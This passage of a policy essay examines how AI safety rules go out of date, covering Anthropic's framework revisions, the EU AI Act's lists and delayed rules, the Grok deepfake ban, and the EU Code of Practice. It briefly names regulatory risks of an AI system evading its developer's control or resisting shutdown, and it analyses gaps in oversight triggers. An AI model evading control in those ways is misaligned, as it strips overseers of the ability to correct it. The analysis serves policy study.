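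By the standard used for Zeebrugge, the record only partly shows drift. Several revisions reduced effort or gave the company more discretion, including the longer interval, the missing buffer and the less specific safeguards. Anthropic now considers specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Other revisions did the opposite, and the largest change, the end of the unconditional commitment, was a single deliberate decision with published reasons. Competition can push a company toward one large decision as well as many small ones, but a model of gradual adaptation explains the large decision poorly.

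Anthropic has one rule aimed at this kind of loosening. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, the company says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it missed that goal. It keeps old versions online so outsiders can compare them. Anthropic could apply the same rule to thresholds and intervals, and state with each revision whether an existing model would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

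## Lists of regulated uses and risks in EU law

A company can rewrite its own list in weeks, but legislators or regulators must complete a set procedure to change a list in law, which makes it harder to keep current. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has a list of banned practices in Article 5, including social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A company that sells a system for one of these uses will have to meet requirements such as those on documentation, data quality and human oversight.

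### Who can change the lists

The table combines the official text of the review clause, from the European Commission's *Article 112*, with the Commission's first annual review of both lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

| Part of the Act | What it takes to change it | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | New legislation | Every year |
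| High-risk uses within the eight areas (Annex III) | A delegated act | Every year |
| The eight areas themselves | New legislation | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission, the EU's executive, adopts under powers the legislators have given it. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. To add a high-risk use, the Commission must show that the use belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce overall protection.

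By the earlier formula, an entry can be stale for nearly *T + L*, the review interval plus the revision time, if conditions change just after a review. For a high-risk use, *T* is 12 months. If the Commission takes six months to draft a delegated act (an invented figure) and nobody extends the three-month objection period, *L* is nine months and the total is 21 months. For a new area, *T* is 48 months. If legislation took as long as the AI Act did, nearly 39 months from proposal to publication, the total would be about 87 months, or more than seven years.

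These are worst cases, because the Commission can propose legislation or adopt a delegated act whenever it sees the need, without waiting for a review. The EU's lists are therefore not strictly fixed, but slow legislation can make them nearly as slow to correct as fixed ones.

The first annual review also shows that a scheduled review may find little. The Commission consulted the member states in May and June 2025 and issued its report on 20 May 2026, 657 days after the Act entered into force. Most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to amend Article 5, mainly because its bans had applied only since February 2025 and had given them little experience to draw on. That is a good reason not to judge whether the existing bans work, but a weaker reason not to look for missing ones, since a regulator learns little about dangers that nobody has banned by enforcing a ban on social scoring.

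One member state suggested an addition: AI systems intended to develop or distribute harmful malware. The European Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, but flagged it for further monitoring.

### Uses that change a little at a time

Annex III classifies a system by its intended purpose, which suits a product made for one job, but a general-purpose system can be used for many. The Act deals with this by transferring the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

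That works if somebody makes a clear decision. Suppose instead that a recruiter starts by asking a chatbot to tidy up interview notes. A few months later the recruiter asks it to summarise applications, then to suggest which ones to read first, and eventually reads only those. Each step saves time. The chatbot is now filtering job applications, a use that Annex III lists, though nobody may ever have thought they were deploying a high-risk system.

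This imagined case fits Rasmussen's account of drift well. The Annex III entry covers what the recruiter ends up doing, so the case does not show that the list is out of date. The employer could find the problem by periodically checking what staff actually use the chatbot for, but a yearly review of Annex III would not help.

### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal said almost nothing about general-purpose models. They entered the law during the negotiations.

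| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts a position that covers general-purpose AI systems | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts a position with duties for foundation models, a similar category | 25 |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament and the Council reach a political agreement | 31 |
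| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act | 38 |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on general-purpose models starts to apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can start fining the models' providers | 63 |

*Responsibilities of the European Commission* (2024), a chart of the Act's deadlines, lists the dates of publication and application. The duties began to apply 32 months, and the fines 44 months, after the release of ChatGPT.

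Legislators had noticed the gap before ChatGPT was released. A Council draft mentioned general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year earlier. Most of the delay was therefore *L*, the time it took to agree on a rule and bring it into force. Legislators were also lucky that the Act was still under negotiation, because they could add a chapter without reopening a finished law.

The proposal sorted AI by intended purpose, and developers then made a product that people could use for nearly anything. Its categories would have fitted that product badly from the first day, so drift does not explain this gap, even though many people adopted the product gradually.

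The new chapter of the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced models, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice discussed below, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations for such models. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The threshold may therefore become too strict as technology advances, which is an exception to the claim that stale lists tend to be too lax. The Commission can update it by delegated act.

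### A new ban in eleven months

In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok. *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that users were soon making realistic sexualised images of real women and girls without their consent. The nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that users generated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January. The list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the EU AI Act did not include this use.

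The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since 5 January |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | EU lawmakers reach a political deal that includes a ban | 65 |
| 8 May | News of a provisional agreement between Parliament and the Council | 123 |
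| 16 June | Parliament approves the amendments | 162 |
| 29 June | The Council approves them | 175 |
| 24 July | The EU publishes the regulation | 200 |
| 27 July | The regulation enters into force | 203 |
| 2 December | The bans apply | 331 |

The dates between March and publication come from the account of the Grok scandal, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), MLex's *EU lawmakers approve nudifier app ban in AI omnibus package* (2026) and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

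Eleven months is fast for EU law and was probably close to the best the EU could do. Parliament and the Council could add the bans to a bill they were already negotiating, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the rules and delay some of them. Even so, 128 of the 331 days were a waiting period after the regulation entered into force.

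The annual review came too late to start the process, since the Commission's report is dated twelve days after the news of the provisional agreement. A scandal had prompted the process instead, although no rule required a review in response, and a scandal that caused less outrage might not have done so.

Counting from January 2026 makes the delay look shorter than it was. An app called DeepNude was already making fake nude images from photographs of women in June 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the Act. Measured from then, the ban took more than seven years. In the original Act, legislators chose to require labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) but did not ban sexual ones, so the list omitted an existing hazard from the start.

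They may have thought that other laws were enough. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), two policy specialists at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, pointed out in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly address how such images spread on platforms. The new bans apply earlier, when a company offers the tool or somebody uses it.

The scale changed in January. A tool that people once had to seek out was now part of a large social network. The change took days and followed one product decision, so drift is a poor explanation for it.

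The wording of the bans could make them last, because it fixes the harm but lets the required protection improve with the technology. A company breaks the law if it sells a system that is intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council consider safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A filter that was adequate in 2026 may therefore not be adequate in 2028.

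A week before the EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

### High-risk rules that have not started

The same package postponed most of the high-risk rules. Companies must now meet the requirements for Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities to apply them. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems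 were also still a draft in July 2026.

By December 2027, more than six and a half years will have passed since the Commission proposed the Act. An entry in Annex III does little to control a hazard until someone has to act on it. This is a more immediate problem than the list going out of date, which may not have happened by then.

A transitional rule could leave a gap after that date too. Private companies can keep using a high-risk system that was already on the market, without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. If an employer used such a system first to sort applications for one department and later for the whole company, errors would have greater consequences, but the exemption would probably continue because the design had not changed. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

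### A code with a list and a duty to look further

The EU treats the most advanced general-purpose models separately. On 10 July 2025, the Commission released the Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

Companies that sign the chapter have to assess four named risks for every such model:

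- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Each company must also compile a list of further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, taking into account incidents, near misses and what it learns from monitoring its models in use. It then decides which of these risks are systemic. The code describes a procedure for finding new risks, whereas OpenAI's old category for "unknown unknowns" only named the problem.

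The procedure has limits, as the Grok case suggests. The chapter gives non-consensual intimate images as an example of a risk to consider, and xAI had signed the chapter in 2025. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can make such images, so a company could consider the risk and reasonably leave it off its list.

The code also requires companies to assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months and, generally, to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. Between these dates, a company must update a report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined".

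The code lists "access to additional tools" as an example of grounds for an update. If a developer gives its model a tool that materially changes what the model can do, the developer has to complete a new assessment before releasing the change. This rule would cover much of the new scaffolding that raised scores on ARC-AGI-3. It is weaker when a customer or hobbyist builds the scaffolding, because the developer first has to find out about it and then only has to respond within "a reasonable amount of time".

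The code also requires an update if the model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems" have changed materially or will do so. This goes beyond Anthropic's rule for extra analyses, which applies mostly when a model becomes more capable. But the code sets no numerical threshold for a material change. If the share of users who let an agent act without asking grows by one percentage point a week, the change over a year is very large even though no single week's change is material.

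The six-monthly update might not catch this either. A company can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) have not changed. The conditions do not name use, so whether a change in use requires an update depends largely on what counts as an affordance. An appendix lists the level of human oversight and the number of users under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", but does not specify which of them are affordances. If neither counts as an affordance, a company could skip the update for a model that people were using much more widely and checking much less. The yearly assessment of the framework would still have to consider how people use the company's models, so the longest wait would be about a year instead of six months.

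A company must complete a full assessment before it puts a new model on the market, though it can do less if the model is similar to one already judged safe. For a model that only employees use, the code requires lighter tests at trigger points the company chooses. A company could therefore replace the model inside its own coding agent, the kind of sudden change that worried Carlucci and colleagues, without doing a full assessment first.

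The code requires each report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's argument for accepting the risks would no longer hold, which comes close to what Leveson recommended. If one of these conditions occurs, the company has reason to update the report. A company could use this requirement to address the problem with gradual change by writing, for example, that its argument fails once more than 60% of users let the agent run commands without approval. The code does not require a number, so a company could also state a condition too vague to test.

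The code can also go stale. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. They also worried that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, was so busy with urgent deadlines that "it is nobody's job" to watch the frontier of AI development. They proposed a special unit to do this. In the formula, such a unit would shorten *d*, the time it takes to notice a change, which neither a better list nor a shorter review interval can do.

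### A general duty instead of a list

Rasmussen described a more radical solution, the general duty clause in US workplace law. Detailed rules took American regulators six to ten years to produce, and technology was changing quickly, so the law also requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognised hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious harm, even if no specific rule covers them. The law sets the goal, and the company works out the details because it knows its own equipment.

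The wait for the Annex III rules happens to fall within Rasmussen's range of six to ten years. The comparison is loose, because Rasmussen's figure covers only the writing of rules, while the EU's includes negotiations, standards and a transition period. But both suggest that several generations of AI models can appear before detailed rules are in place.

A similar duty for AI might require companies to control any recognised hazard of serious harm from their systems. A regulator could then have acted against image tools like Grok's in January 2026 without waiting for a new ban, because people had recognised the hazard years before. In the formula, a general duty removes most of *L* but not *d*, because, like a list, it doesn't cover a hazard until people have recognised it.

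Critics in Rasmussen's time objected that such laws were "too loose and not easily enforceable" because they left so much to companies. Governments responded by requiring companies to document how they carried out the duty and to show this to regulators, local officials and the people at risk. Rasmussen thought the approach also depended on whether decision-makers understood the hazards and would give safety enough resources. AI developers probably understand their models better than any regulator does, but it is less certain that they will give safety enough resources, since some of their safeguards now depend on what competitors do.

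### Why put a list in law

With a list, companies know in advance what they may not do. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that breaking the new bans can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine of that size is hard to justify if the company could not have known what was banned.

Lists are also easier to enforce than a general duty. An inspector can usually check whether a product sorts job applications. To enforce a general duty, the inspector would have to prove that a hazard was recognised and that the company did too little about it, and the company could send a larger team of experts to dispute this. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, partly because this kind of supervision takes so much skill.

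Another advantage of a list is equal treatment. Two companies that sell the same kind of hiring software fall under the same entry in Annex III. Under a general duty, the result may depend on which company has better lawyers or which official handles the case. The new bans lose some of this advantage because officials in different countries could disagree about which safeguards are reasonable.

A list in law is hard to weaken quietly, and this is the argument for lists most relevant to drift. Anthropic could exclude two kinds of insider from a security standard in a revision it called minor, but the Commission has to make a public case for removing a use from Annex III, and Parliament or the Council can block the removal. A general duty offers less protection because officials could accept slightly weaker safeguards every year, as in the normalization of deviance, without changing the text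 of the law.

Legislators can still weaken a law openly, as they did with the 2026 package. Besides delaying the high-risk rules, they narrowed the definition of a safety component and softened the duty to train staff in the use of AI. They cited the burden on companies, so the cost pressure that Rasmussen saw in organisations also affects legislatures. But they made these changes in one public decision, with reasons and a vote, so citizens who disagree know who is responsible.

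This case for lists is persuasive where people already understand the harm, as with hiring software or sexual deepfakes, but less so for general-purpose models, because legislators cannot list uses that nobody has thought of yet. For these models, the EU code's mix of named risks, a duty to search for others, and triggers seems better, provided that companies define the triggers precisely enough for someone else to check.

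California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mixes the two approaches differently. Its short list of catastrophic risks includes a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An incident counts only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers write their own frameworks for managing these risks and must review them at least once a year.

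A developer in California can change its framework as quickly as it likes, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule addresses the risk that developers will quietly weaken their frameworks, without slowing changes much. A developer can still weaken its framework publicly, and the law's list of risks changes only when the legislature acts. That list doesn't include harmful manipulation, one of the four risks named in the EU code.
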